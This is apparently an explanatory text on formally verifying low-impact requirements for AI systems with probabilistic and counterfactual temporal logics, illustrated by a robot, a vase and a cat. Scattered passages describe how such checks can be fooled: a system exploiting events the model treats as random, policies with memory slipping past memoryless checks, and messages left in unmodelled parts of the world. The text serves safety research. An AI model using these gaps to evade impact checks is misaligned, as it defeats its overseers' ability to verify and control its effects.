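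| Requirement | A pass is reliable if the generator returns | An alarm is reliable if the generator returns |
|---|---|---|
| Every idle run with the same inputs is close | all possible idle runs with those inputs | only possible ones |
| Some idle run is close | only possible idle runs | all possible ones |

A generator that allows too many runs raises false alarms under the first requirement and excuses real damage under the second. A second theorem relaxes the conditions by requiring the constructed runs to match the real ones only on what the formula inspects. A generator for low impact may therefore ignore everything except the protected features, the inputs and whatever it needs to predict them. These results do not help if the world model is wrong about what would have happened.

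In a deterministic model, the monitor simulates one idle step for each real step. If the idle world could develop in several ways, the monitor keeps the set of states it might be in, as the model checker did, but along just one actual run. Each step takes at most one pass through the model, so a monitor can enforce "some idle run is close" on models where checking every run in advance would take far too long. But it raises the alarm only after the features have drifted apart, when the vase may already be broken.

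In one experiment, a robot crossed a 10 × 10 grid towards a secret target while an observer saw only which area it was in. The monitor looked for a violation, meaning two runs with the same public instructions but different visible routes. With a generator that sampled alternative runs, it typically found a violation after observing one or two runs. Without the generator, it often needed hundreds, and for long instructions it had found nothing when it stopped after 2,048 runs.

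In a related experiment, a generator that built every run with the same visible route was much slower than one that looked for a single suitable run. A monitor for generalized noninterference that relied on 200 observed runs reported violations in several of 30 small programs where a search of the program itself found the run missing from those 200.

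## How should two random futures be paired?

In a model without chance, the environment's inputs determine which idle run to compare with which actual run. In an MDP, the transitions themselves are random, and the model doesn't specify how the random outcomes in one run relate to those in another. To know how often the vase ends up broken in one world and whole in the other, a designer needs a joint distribution over pairs of runs as well as the probability distribution over runs under each policy. A pairing, or coupling, is a joint distribution that preserves each run's own distribution. Most MDPs with random transitions allow infinitely many pairings, and "the probability that the two futures differ" is undefined until somebody picks one.

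### One vase, several answers

If the cat is equally likely to jump either way, the vase breaks with probability 0.5 whether or not the robot moves it.

One way to pair the runs is to treat them as independent, as if they happened in two houses, each with its own cat. Even if the robot does nothing, the vase then breaks in exactly one of the houses half the time.

Another way to pair the futures is to have the cat make the same jump in both runs. The outcomes then never differ if the robot does nothing, but always differ if it moves the vase, because a jump that breaks the vase on one shelf misses it on the other.

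The cat could be replaced with a lorry that passes the house with probability 0.5 and shakes the vase off whichever shelf it stands on. The seven states of the cat's MDP also describe the lorry, because each end state still records where the vase stood and whether it broke, and every transition probability is the same. But if both runs share the same lorry, the vase breaks in both or in neither.

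| How the runs are compared | Robot leaves the vase | Robot moves the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of different outcomes, independent runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of different outcomes, same cat | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of different outcomes, same lorry | 0 | 0 |

Values in between are also possible. If a cat causes three in ten of the dangerous moments and a lorry causes the rest, the MDP is still the same, and moving the vase changes the outcome with probability 0.3.

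The choice of pairing matters less when the outcomes are less random. If the cat jumps left nine times in ten, the outcomes differ with probability between 0.8 and 1, depending on the pairing. The minimum over all pairings, here 0.8, is the total variation distance between the two outcome distributions.

More data would not show whether cats or lorries were responsible. Among a thousand houses with the vase on the left and a thousand with it on the right, about half the vases in each group would break either way. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) makes the general point that several mechanisms can fit a fully specified MDP equally well and still disagree about what would have happened. An observer has to know something about the mechanism to choose between them, for instance from having seen a cat in the house.

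The HyperLTL version of the inaction requirement already includes a choice of pairing, because it compares only runs with the same inputs and so puts the same cat in both. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure doesn't require a pairing because it compares probabilities. In Naiff and Goel's measure, the expected size of the largest gap depends on the pairing when both the actual and the baseline features are random. For the robot that moves the vase, that expected size could be 0, 0.5 or 1.

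### Separating the rules from the luck

A structural causal model provides a pairing by separating a system's rules from its luck. It has noise variables, which nobody observes, and functions that compute everything else from its direct causes and the noise. For an MDP, the model is

S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t), U(t)) and A(t) = π(S(t))

where S is the state, A the action, π the policy and U the noise. Once the noise has a value, the run is deterministic. To pair two policies, one runs both on the same noise. In the house with the cat, U is the direction of the jump, and f breaks the vase if it stands where the cat lands. In the house with the lorry, U records whether the lorry passes, and f ignores the shelf.

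Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, use such models in PCFTL (Probabilistic CounterFactual Temporal Logic). They describe it as the first probabilistic temporal logic with operators for interventions and counterfactuals. Its main operator is

I@t. P≥p(φ)

where I is a change to the system, usually a different policy, and φ is a temporal formula with time limits. The truth of the formula depends on a path that somebody has observed so far. It is true if φ would have had probability at least p had the change I taken effect t steps before the end of that path and stayed in force.

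When t = 0, this is an interventional question about the future, namely how likely φ is if the policy changes now. If I is also empty, the operator reduces to the ordinary probability of φ. When t is greater than 0, it is a counterfactual question about the past. A further operator, Δ, gives the difference between the probabilities under two interventions.

Kazemi and Paoletti do not discuss impact measures, but a low-impact requirement fits their notation. Let "idle" be the intervention that replaces the robot's policy with doing nothing, and let H be a time limit. The requirement

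Δ@0(∅, idle). P≤ε(F[0,H] broken) and Δ@0(∅, idle). P≥−ε(F[0,H] broken)

limits how far the robot's policy may raise or lower the probability of breakage compared with idleness. For the robot that moves the vase, the difference is 0, so the requirement holds at any tolerance. The choice of causal model cannot affect this result, because each of the two probabilities comes from the MDP alone. Logics for probabilistic hyperproperties, such as HyperPCTL, can also express this kind of comparison, but as Kazemi and Paoletti point out, they have no counterfactual operator.

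That operator is useful after an accident. Suppose the robot moved the vase, the cat jumped and the vase broke. The query

idle@2. P=?(F[2,2] broken)

goes back two steps, makes the robot idle from there on, and returns the probability that the vase would be broken now. Answering it takes three steps. The first, abduction, works out which noise could have produced the observed path. The second, action, puts the idle policy in place of the robot's. The third, prediction, runs the changed model on the noise from the first step.

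In practice, Kazemi and Paoletti draw noise at random, keep only the draws that would have produced what they observed, run the new policy on those draws and count how often φ holds. A sequential test stops sampling once the evidence is strong enough. In tests on four small grid worlds with neural-network policies, no verdict took more than 125 sampled runs. Every temporal operator needs a deadline, so the method cannot check "close forever". Kazemi and Paoletti also exclude formulas with one causal operator inside another, because the number of samples grows exponentially with the depth of nesting.

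The counterfactual can also continue past the end of the observed path, with the model reusing the inferred noise up to the present and drawing fresh noise afterwards. A low-impact monitor needs this to detect damage that takes time to appear. If the robot has pushed a vase to the edge of the shelf, the vase may still be intact today, as it would be without the robot, but it is more likely to break tomorrow.

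### What the noise model assumes

Since an MDP contains neither the cat's rule nor the lorry's, PCFTL needs a rule from somewhere else. Kazemi and Paoletti use the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag proposed. For every possible next state s, the model draws a random number G(s) from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The next state is the one with the largest value of

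log P(s | S(t), A(t)) + G(s)

This procedure picks each state with exactly the probability the MDP gives it. It also yields counterfactuals, because the same random numbers can be combined with the probabilities for a different action.

In the vase example, the result depends on how the designer defines the end states. In the seven-state model, each shelf has its own two end states, so each has its own random numbers. After the robot has moved the vase and it has broken, the model gives a probability of 0.5 that it would have broken anyway, as if each shelf had its own cat. A designer might instead merge the end states into "broken" and "whole", since only breakage matters. Merging them does not change the probability of breakage under any policy. But both shelves now share the same two random numbers and the same two probabilities, so the model picks the same end state for both and is certain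 that the vase would have broken anyway. If a cat broke the vase, the true probability is 0, because the robot put the vase where the cat landed.

The Gumbel-max model behaves this way because it satisfies counterfactual stability. Under this condition, if outcome i happened, a different action could have led to outcome j instead only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. Oberst and Sontag motivate the condition with an example. Outcomes 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under one action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under another. We can simulate either action by dividing a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per outcome, each as long as the outcome's probability, and picking a random point on the line. Suppose the first action led to outcome 2. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same point gives outcome 3 under the second action.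 If 3 and 4 swap places, it gives outcome 4. The change from 2 to 3 is odd, and stability rules it out, because the second action leaves outcome 2 as likely as before and makes outcome 3 less likely.

Stability is attractive in this example, but in the model with merged end states it rules out the cat. Oberst and Sontag prove that, for outcomes with only two values, stability implies monotonicity, a condition used in epidemiology. Under monotonicity, an action that makes an outcome more likely overall never prevents it in any individual case. The probability that the outcome differs between the paired runs then equals the difference between its probabilities with and without the action. So for a single yes-or-no feature, a designer who assumes monotonicity and pairs the runs gets the same number as one who never pairs them. Pairing also gives the designer a verdict on each particular run,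 but that verdict is only as reliable as the monotonicity assumption.

Kazemi and Paoletti averaged their counterfactuals over many observed paths and found the result indistinguishable from direct simulation of the new policy. This supports their sampling procedure but not their choice of causal model, because every causal model that reproduces the MDP passes the same test. Under one such model, in a house with a cat, a vase that broke would have survived on the other shelf, and one that survived would have broken. Averaged over many houses, that also gives a breakage rate of 0.5.

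In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) compute bounds that hold for every causal model, so they don't have to choose one. Each value of the noise is a table that lists the next state for every state and action. The house with the vase has seven states and two actions, which makes 7 to the power of 14, or about 678 billion, possible tables. Searching through the probability distributions over such tables would be infeasible for larger models, but Lally and colleagues prove that short formulas can replace the search.

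One of these formulas covers the case in which the observed action and the alternative lead to entirely different sets of next states, as in the seven-state house. Let r be the probability that the MDP gave to what happened, and p the probability of the outcome in question under the alternative. The counterfactual probability then lies between

max(0, (p + r − 1)/r) and min(1, p/r)

When the cat is equally likely to jump either way, p and r are both 0.5, and the range is 0 to 1. Now suppose the cat jumps left nine times in ten. If the robot moved the vase to the right and it survived, which had probability 0.9, the probability that it would have broken on the left is between 0.89 and 1, so the robot very probably saved it. If the vase broke on the right, which had probability 0.1, the range is again 0 to 1, so the MDP gives no information about whether the robot was to blame.

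For cases where the sets of next states overlap, Lally and colleagues add two conditions, stability and one of their own called counterfactual monotonicity. The second requires that an outcome that could have happened but did not does not become more likely in hindsight. They show that the Gumbel-max model can violate this. In a three-state example, the model raises the probability of such an outcome from 0.6 to 0.65, while the two conditions together give exactly 0.6. A designer can drop either condition where it does not fit.

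In their experiments, these conditions mattered less than the amount of randomness in the world. The bounds had an average width of 0.08 in a grid world with little randomness and 0.55 in a more random version. Without the two conditions, the widths were 0.10 and 0.65. In the more random version, their algorithm, which plans for the worst causal model, stayed with the observed actions unless it could guarantee something better. A low-impact requirement that must hold in every causal model would have a similar effect. It would let the robot leave the vase alone, but at even odds it would forbid moving the vase at any tolerance below 1, because the mechanism might be a cat.

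These bounds treat the MDP's probabilities as exact. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) allows each probability to lie in an interval, as when it is estimated from a limited number of runs. If the two probabilities of 0.9 in the vase example might each be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, the lower bound on the chance that the robot saved the vase falls from 0.89 to 0.82.

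### Seeing the robot act and making it act

A designer with a log of the robot's behaviour might compare the days on which it acted with the days on which it did not. Suppose one day in ten is stormy. On stormy days the vase breaks with probability 0.5 if it stays on the shelf and 0.2 if the robot puts it on the floor. On calm days it breaks with probability 0.01 either way. The robot puts the vase on the floor only on stormy days.

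A robot can roughly halve the probability that a vase breaks, even if the vase breaks more often on days when the robot acts. Suppose the robot acts on 10% of days. On those days, the vase breaks with probability 0.2, but would break with probability 0.5 if the robot were off. On other days, the probability is 0.01 either way. The overall probability of breakage is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059 with the robot off and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029 with it on. Comparing 0.2 with 0.01 makes the robot look dangerous because it acts on the days when the vase is most at risk.

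The first comparison conditions on the robot's action, which selects the days when the action happened, and those are the stormy ones. The second intervenes on the action, setting it while leaving the weather as it was. A low-impact requirement needs the second comparison, because the first attributes the storm's effects to the robot. A counterfactual in PCFTL conditions the noise on what happened and then intervenes on the policy.

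Armstrong and Levinstein's requirement also conditions on whether the AI is on, but an unstable gas may block the switch-on signal at random, like the coin toss in a randomised medical trial. Whether the AI is on therefore carries no information about the weather that day, so any difference between the two groups of worlds comes from the signal or its consequences.

In an MDP whose states record the storm, the two operations agree as long as the designer compares actions taken in the same state. On a stormy day, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5 under either one. The operations can disagree when the state leaves out something that influenced the choice of action. Suppose somebody learns a world model from the log of a housekeeper who checked the forecast before moving the vase, but the log omits the forecast. The model then gives a 20% chance of breakage when the vase is on the floor and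 1% when it is on the shelf, as though these were effects of the move. Any verification tool run on this model would prove that leaving the vase on the shelf is the safer policy. Kazemi and Paoletti, like Lally and colleagues, assume that no hidden common causes of this kind exist.

### Each run or the average

A paired comparison can catch changes that averages hide. Oberst and Sontag begin by asking whether a machine-learned treatment policy would have caused the death of patients who lived under their doctors' policy. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients survive under each policy. They may be the same 500 people, or the learned policy may save 500 who would have died and kill 500 who would have lived. Comparing survival rates cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters in court because, as Oberst and Sontag note, a malpractice claim has to show that the injury would not have happened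 without the breach in the standard of care.

One reply is that if every patient had an even chance under both policies, the switch was not a bad prospect for anyone. This reply is weaker if somebody could have known more. If a blood test predicts which drug works for which patient, a comparison that starts after the test shows a large difference for each patient, while one that starts before it shows none. The same happens with the vase if the cat crouches before it jumps and the MDP records which way it faces before the robot acts. Starting from a state in which the cat faces left, the vase breaks with probability 1 if the robot leaves it in place and 0 if the robot moves it. The difference between the two probabilities is now 1, but it was 0 without the crouch. So the comparison of probabilities also depends on the modeller's choice of what the state already determines when the AI system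 acts.

Pairing the runs independently is harder to defend. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. To stop it from protecting things that would have been lost anyway, they give credit for a task only if a reference agent, which has done nothing until then, can complete it too. Their algorithm draws the random events for the two agents separately. They prove that this reward gives the agent no reason to interfere in deterministic environments, but the vase example shows what goes wrong when the environment is random.

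Suppose a future task needs a whole vase, and a separate cat visits each agent. If the robot is idle, its vase and the reference agent's vase each survive with probability 0.5, so both survive with probability 0.25. If the robot locks its cat out, its own vase is safe and the probability that both survive rises to 0.5. The robot therefore has a reason to interfere with the cat. If the same cat visits both agents, the probability is 0.5 whether or not the robot locks it out, so the robot no longer has that reason. An appendix to the paper argues for conditioning on the random seed, which amounts to using the same cat.

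The main objection to comparing individual runs is chaos. Arbital's *Safe impact measure*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, considers measuring impact by the expected shift in the position of every atom. If the world contains even one process in which tiny disturbances grow, even a sneeze eventually leads to an enormous shift. Every plan then counts as high impact, so the measure cannot single out the dangerous ones.

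A toy model of the weather shows how this happens and why averages are unaffected. The weather is a number between 0 and 1. At each step it doubles, and if the result is 1 or more, the whole part is dropped, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. It rains whenever the number is above 0.5. Suppose the starting value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the robot's movements shift it by one billionth. The gap between the two runs doubles at every step and reaches 0.54 after 29 steps. It then rains in exactly one of the two worlds about 93% of the time, although both worlds had the same value before the shift and no other source of chance. Yet the probability of rain is 0.5 in both worlds at every step, because the shift and the doubling both leave the number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

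Better simulation doesn't easily solve this either. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025) reports experiments in which slight uncertainty about the model, or chaotic dynamics, led to large gaps between predicted and true counterfactual sequences. A monitor that replays a run with the AI system idle has the same problem, because small errors in the replay grow just as the robot's own disturbances do.

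*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses averages for this reason. SafeLife is a test environment for side effects. The agent moves through a grid of cells that live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so small changes can spread. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new living cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that a single idle state is not a usable baseline in a chaotic environment. They run the level once with the agent and once without it, record 1,000 successive states from each run after the episode ends, and calculate how often each cell contains each type of life. The impact is the earth mover's distance between the two patterns, which is roughly the amount of life that would have to move to turn one pattern into the other, multiplied by how far it would have to move.

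Some SafeLife levels contain both random patterns that grow back after a disturbance and oscillating patterns that do not. A safe agent should prefer to walk through the random ones. Comparing single states would penalise it for that, because the random cells end up in different places every time. The averaged comparison mostly ignores such differences. Two idle runs with random cells still show a distance of about 10% of the average number of random cells, but this distance shrinks as one samples more states. With independent pairing, the idle robot's score of 0.5 does not shrink however many pairs one samples.

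Wainwright and Eckersley use successive states from one run as a substitute for many runs, which works only if the idle world keeps revisiting the same mixture of states. If a vase can break without the robot and stays broken, a thousand successive states from one idle run would all show a broken vase or all show a whole one, so a designer would have to sample many separate runs. Averaging cell by cell can also miss changes in which events happen together. Suppose that without the robot the cat always breaks exactly one of two vases, each with probability 0.5, and that with the robot it breaks both or neither, each with probability 0.5. Each vase is as likely to break as before, but the owner now has an even chance of losing both.

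A designer does not have to treat all chance alike. The requirement can share some sources of chance between the two runs and average over the rest:

for every value c of the shared inputs, | P(φ given c, AI system acting) − P(φ given c, idle) | ≤ ε

If the two futures share no random inputs, this compares the two overall probabilities, and the robot that moves the vase scores 0. If c is the cat's jump, the robot scores 1. The weather can be left out of c, so that the robot is penalized for changing how often it rains but not for changing whether it rains on a particular day next month. As in the models without chance, the AI system must not be able to influence the inputs in c.

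The choice of pairing should also depend on what the AI system can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if their AI has trouble forecasting a chaotic quantity, the quantity's probabilities with and without the AI will probably be close, which helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. But a system that can forecast what the designer's model treats as chance can exploit it. If the robot can tell from the cat's ears which way the cat will jump, but the model treats the jump as random, the robot can break any vase it chooses while the probability in the model stays at one half. Anything the system can foresee therefore belongs in the state or in c.

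## Which probabilistic logics can state the requirement, and when is checking undecidable?

HyperLTL can require that the vase breaks in both runs or in neither, but it cannot limit a change in the probability of breakage to five percentage points. That takes a logic that compares probabilities, such as HyperPCTL, PHL or Disintegration Temporal Logic (DTL). These three use only the model's probabilities, without the causal model that PCFTL needs. Their papers do not discuss AI impact measures, but each logic has a formula that is easy to turn into a low-impact requirement.

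### HyperPCTL: comparing starting states

HyperPCTL began as a logic for Markov chains. A Markov chain is an MDP whose policy somebody has already fixed, so each state has a single probability distribution over next states. HyperPCTL formulas pick starting states and compare the probabilities of events from each. Suppose the model has a starting state labelled "on", from which the robot acts, and another labelled "off", from which it can only do nothing. The low-impact requirement is then

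∀s. ∀s′. (on_s ∧ off_s′) → P(F broken_s) − P(F broken_s′) ≤ ε

This limits how much the robot may raise the probability of breakage. A copy with the two probabilities swapped limits how much the robot may lower it.

*Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) adds quantifiers over policies to cover MDPs. If a designer puts ∀σ in front of the formula and lets both runs follow σ, the requirement applies to every policy the robot could have.

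Each probability in the formula concerns one run, so the pairing of runs makes no difference. It matters once a single probability covers both runs, as in

P(G(broken_s ↔ broken_s′)) ≥ 1 − ε

HyperPCTL evaluates this on two copies of the model and multiplies their transition probabilities, which makes the copies independent. If the cat is equally likely to jump either way, even an idle robot then fails at any tolerance below 0.5. A designer can make the cat jump the same way in both runs by writing the direction of the jump into the starting state and comparing only starting states with the same direction. But HyperPCTL lets a policy depend on the whole state, so "for every policy" then includes policies that use the direction of the jump before it happens.

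### PHL: comparing policies

PHL (Probabilistic Hyper Logic) adds probabilities and quantifiers over policies to HyperCTL*. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with two robots in a warehouse that may be heading for the same spot. Their formula for "plan non-interference" limits how much robot 1's probability of getting there can change when robot 2 switches plans while robot 1 makes the same moves.

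If robot 2 is the AI system and robot 1's success is the protected feature, this is a low-impact requirement with a tolerance. It is stricter than the inaction version because it compares every plan of the AI system with every other plan. Two plans that are each within ε of doing nothing can still be 2ε apart.

The inaction version is

∀σ. ∀σ′. (∀π:σ. ∀π′:σ′. G(in_π ↔ in_π′) ∧ G noop_π′) → P(F broken_σ) − P(F broken_σ′) ≤ ε

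Here "in" stands for choices that the model leaves open without assigning probabilities, such as the owner's actions. A policy in this model determines both the robot's moves and the owner's. The bracket restricts the comparison to pairs of policies where the robot is idle under σ′ and every run of σ has the same inputs as every run of σ′.

PHL can also express a single probability over both runs. The model then draws one starting state at random for both runs, which are independent afterwards. If that state includes the direction of the jump, the cat jumps the same way in both runs, and PHL averages over the two directions. But as in HyperPCTL, a policy can read the direction from the state.

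### Why no algorithm covers every case

Each paper proves that no algorithm can check every formula of its logic on every finite MDP. Both proofs start from probabilistic Büchi automata. Such an automaton reads an infinite sequence of letters and moves at random to a new state after each letter. It accepts the sequence if it has a positive probability of visiting certain states infinitely often. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether it accepts at least one sequence.

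In the proofs, a policy chooses the letters, and the MDP's random transitions simulate the automaton's. The formula requires all runs to have the same letters, so the policy cannot base the next letter on the automaton's state. It also requires runs to visit accepting states infinitely often with positive probability. A policy that satisfies the formula exists exactly when the automaton accepts some sequence of letters. The policy can need unlimited memory, because that sequence is infinite and may never settle into a repeating pattern.

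Dimitrova and colleagues prove that checking is undecidable for the whole class of formulas that the inaction version belongs to. A particular formula in that class could still be decidable, but a similar argument shows that the inaction version is not. The argument uses a machine that reads a finite list of letters, moves at random after each, and ends in an accepting or a rejecting state. No algorithm can decide in general whether some list makes such a machine accept with probability above 1/2.

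Suppose the machine is in the house, and pressing a button at the start makes it run and read the owner's inputs as letters. When the owner enters "stop", the machine smashes the vase if it is in an accepting state. If the robot does not press the button, nothing ever breaks. With a tolerance of 1/2, the requirement holds exactly if no list of inputs makes the machine accept with probability above 1/2. Whether such a list exists is undecidable, so no algorithm can always check the requirement.

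The difficulty comes from requiring every run of σ to have the same inputs as every run of σ′, which makes the owner's inputs a fixed list that cannot react to random outcomes. A program can try longer and longer lists and will eventually find a violation if there is one. If there is none, it never stops, and no algorithm can calculate a length at which it could safely stop. A deadline makes the number of lists finite. If only breakage within 20 steps counts and the owner has two options at each step, there are about a million.

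Assigning probabilities to the owner's behaviour also removes this difficulty, because there are then no inputs left to match and the probability of breakage with the robot idle is a single number. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) shows that such comparisons can often be checked in polynomial time.

### Policies that forget

Considering fewer policies can also make checking decidable. A deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same action in the same state. A finite MDP has finitely many of these policies, so an algorithm can try them all, which makes checking decidable for both logics. Dimitrova and colleagues extend this to deterministic policies with any fixed number of memory states.

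For HyperPCTL formulas with one "for every policy", Ábrahám and colleagues show that the restricted problem is coNP-complete in the number of states. A single policy that violates the formula is a short proof that the formula fails. Their program uses a constraint solver to search for policies, with one variable for the action in each state. It took about 85 minutes on a 140-state model of a password check, and almost 17 hours on a 20-state model to search for a way to simulate a die with coin tosses.

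If the model leaves no inputs open, the restriction doesn't change the highest or lowest possible probability of breakage, because some deterministic memoryless policy always reaches each one. This is no longer guaranteed when the designer cares about a combination of events.

Suppose a hallway leads to a safe and to a study where a note shows the safe's combination. After each visit the robot returns to the hallway, and the model records only where the robot is. The designer wants to limit the probability that the robot visits the study and later the safe. A deterministic memoryless policy takes the same door every time, so this probability is zero, the same as with the robot off, and a check of only these policies passes at any tolerance. But a robot with one bit of memory can visit the study and then the safe.

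Restricting the policies can also produce a false "no" when the question is whether any policy meets the requirement. Suppose that with the robot off, the cat breaks the vase with probability 0.5, and that the robot's task forces it to lock the cat out. To keep the probability of breakage at 0.5, the robot has to break the vase itself half the time. At each step it can wait or smash. If it never smashes, the probability is 0. If it smashes with any fixed positive probability at each step, the vase breaks sooner or later with probability 1. Ábrahám and colleagues use an MDP of this shape to show that a policy needs both memory and randomness to get anything in between. Here it can toss a coin once, remember the result, and either smash the vase or leave it alone forever. A restricted search reports that no policy with zero impact exists, but a capable system could find this one. (It is also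 a good argument against relying on that requirement.)

In principle, a designer can move the AI system's memory into the model. Checking policies with b memory states is then like checking memoryless policies on a model b times as large. A model with 20 states and two actions in each has about a million deterministic memoryless policies, and one bit of memory raises that to about 10^24. An AI agent that keeps a log or writes notes to files has far more than one bit, since even a ten-letter note has about 141 trillion possible contents.

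Showing that no memoryless policy violates the requirement therefore gives little assurance about a capable system unless something makes the system memoryless. Its operators could restart it before every decision and give it only the current state of the model. They would also have to make sure it cannot leave itself messages in parts of the world that the model omits.

### Checking PHL from two sides

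Dimitrova and colleagues offer two partial procedures for policies with memory. One can prove that a requirement holds, and the other can find violations.

The proving procedure runs two copies of the MDP side by side and keeps only the joint moves that the condition in the bracket allows. That condition must be a safety property, such as "same inputs, and the robot idle in the second copy". A linear program then computes the largest difference in probability that a joint policy, which sees both copies, can achieve. Separate policies see only their own copy and can't achieve a larger difference, so the requirement holds if this maximum is within the tolerance. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

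When the joint policy exceeds the tolerance, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the robot throws the vase onto one of the two shelves at random, and the owner then sends the cat to one of them. With the robot off, the vase is locked away. Under any fixed list of inputs, the cat finds the vase half the time, so the true difference is 0.5. Under a joint policy, the cat's destination can depend on where the vase landed, as long as the cat goes to the same side in both copies. The difference can then reach 1, so the procedure cannot confirm a requirement with a tolerance of 0.5, even though the requirement holds. The check is decidable because it allows inputs to depend on random outcomes in this way.

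The refuting procedure searches for a pair of policies, with at most b memory states, that violates the requirement. One program constructs policies that meet the condition on the runs, and a probabilistic model checker computes the probabilities they produce. If these probabilities stay within the tolerance, the search excludes that pair and continues. The computation required is polynomial in the size of the MDP but exponential in b. If the search finds no violating pair, it rules out violations only within the bound b.

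In the warehouse example, with a tolerance of 0.25, the procedure found a violation on every grid after trying between five and nine candidates. For two robots, constructing the policies took between 12 and 168 seconds on models with 16 to 625 states. With a third robot, it took 556 seconds, 460 of them on the last candidate, even though the model had only 36 states.

### DTL: conditioning on what has happened

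Probabilistic noninterference has two versions. Clarkson and Schneider use one that compares starting states that look alike to an ordinary user, and HyperPCTL can express it. James Gray's original definition requires that, at every step, the secret inputs so far do not change the probability of the next output, given what the ordinary user has entered and seen so far.

The robot that locks the cat out and tosses a coin shows the difference. The vase breaks with probability 0.5 whether the robot is on or off, so the robot passes the on/off comparison. Gray's version also takes account of the robot's own moves. The robot fails this version because the vase breaks with probability 1 once the robot has started to swing at it.

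*Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Carelli and Finkbeiner, July 2026) introduced DTL, partly to express Gray's version. In DTL, P(φ | [A], B) is the probability of φ given the history so far of the labels in A and the entire infinite trace of the labels in B. A single infinite trace usually has probability zero, so the textbook formula for conditional probability would divide zero by zero. DTL avoids this with disintegration, a tool from measure theory, which here amounts to conditioning on longer and longer beginnings of the trace and taking the limit. This limit exists for almost every trace.

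If "move" stands for the robot's moves and "env" for the environment's inputs, Gray's condition becomes

P(G(P(X broken | [move, env, broken]) = P(X broken | [env, broken]))) = 1

If the formula holds, then given the history of the environment and the vase, the robot's past moves make no difference to the chance that the vase is broken at the next step. The formula compares runs that share this recorded history and averages over everything else. If a cat is equally likely to jump to either shelf, a robot that may or may not move the vase satisfies the formula, since the vase has a 0.5 chance of being broken on either shelf. If "env" records the cat crouching before it jumps, the robot fails, because the crouch determines which shelf is safe.

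The translation can go wrong in two ways. DTL formulas apply to Markov chains, so the model already contains the robot's policy. If the robot always smashes the vase, knowing its moves adds no information, and the formula holds even though the robot caused the damage. A designer can prevent this by having the model choose the robot's moves at random, with a positive probability for each. Carelli and Finkbeiner do the same with messages when they define perfect encryption. The model also has to record each move before its effects appear. Otherwise the smash and the broken vase appear in the same step, and no history contains the smash without the broken vase.

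A robot that scares the cat is again a problem, because the formula blames the cat. DTL can check for this:

P(G(P(X env | [move, env, broken]) = P(X env | [env]))) = 1

This holds if neither the robot's moves nor the state of the vase affects the environment's next input. Carelli and Finkbeiner call the general condition the cascade property. Designers can use the formula to test on the model whether two runs can safely share inputs.

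### Equality is cheap and tolerance is not

Both formulas belong to DTL's linear fragment, which allows only equations between two conditional probabilities and comparisons with 1. An algorithm can check such formulas in time polynomial in the size of the Markov chain and exponential in the size of the formula.

The algorithm must cover infinitely many histories. It tracks the probability of each state, both given the robot's moves and without them. With n states, the products of these probabilities form a list of n² numbers, which changes by a linear rule at every step. The lists that satisfy the equation form a linear subspace, like a plane in ordinary space. Requiring the equation to hold for one more step either leaves the subspace unchanged or lowers its dimension, and the dimension can drop only finitely many times. For the seven-state house, 686 rounds are enough, but the same bound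 for a model with a thousand states is two billion.

The linear fragment can express exact zero impact. The designer writes one formula for each possible combination of the next input and the next values of all the features, putting that combination in place of "broken". Checking features one at a time would miss changes in how often particular values occur together. If all the formulas hold, every sequence of moves leads to the same distribution over histories of inputs and features.

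It allows no tolerance, however. A robot that raises the probability of breakage from 0.5 to 0.501 fails just like one that smashes the vase. Probabilities estimated from data will almost never be exactly equal, so most learned models would fail whatever the robot does.

Full DTL can express a tolerance. Let a fair coin decide at the start whether the robot is on or off, and let the label "on" record the result. The requirement is

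P(|P(F broken | on, env) − P(F broken | env)| ≤ ε/2) = 1

The tolerance is halved because the probability without knowing the coin lies midway between the probabilities for "on" and "off". Carelli and Finkbeiner prove that no algorithm can check every formula of full DTL, even when the policy is fixed and the model is only a Markov chain, using the same kind of machine that reads finite lists. The machine in the house shows that checking the tolerance formula itself is undecidable. If the environment enters letters at random, every finite list has a positive probability, so with ε = 1/2 the formula holds exactly if no list makes the machine accept with probability above 1/2. Without "env", the formula only compares averages and is easy to check. A designer who wants both a tolerance and a separate comparison for each course of the environment must either set a deadline or give up the guarantee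 of an answer.

DTL's qualitative fragment allows a tolerance in one place. The outermost probability may be compared with any number, but the probabilities inside it only with 0 or 1. One requirement of this form is

P(P(on ∧ F broken | env) > 0 ∧ P(¬on ∧ F broken | env) = 0) ≤ ε

It limits how often the environment is one in which the vase can break with the robot on but not with it off. If "env" records the cat's jump and the cat is equally likely to go either way, a robot that moves the vase scores 0.5, because the cat jumps right half the time. If the change in risk is the same in every environment, a robot that raises the risk from 1% to 99% scores 0, and one that raises it from zero to one in a million scores 1.

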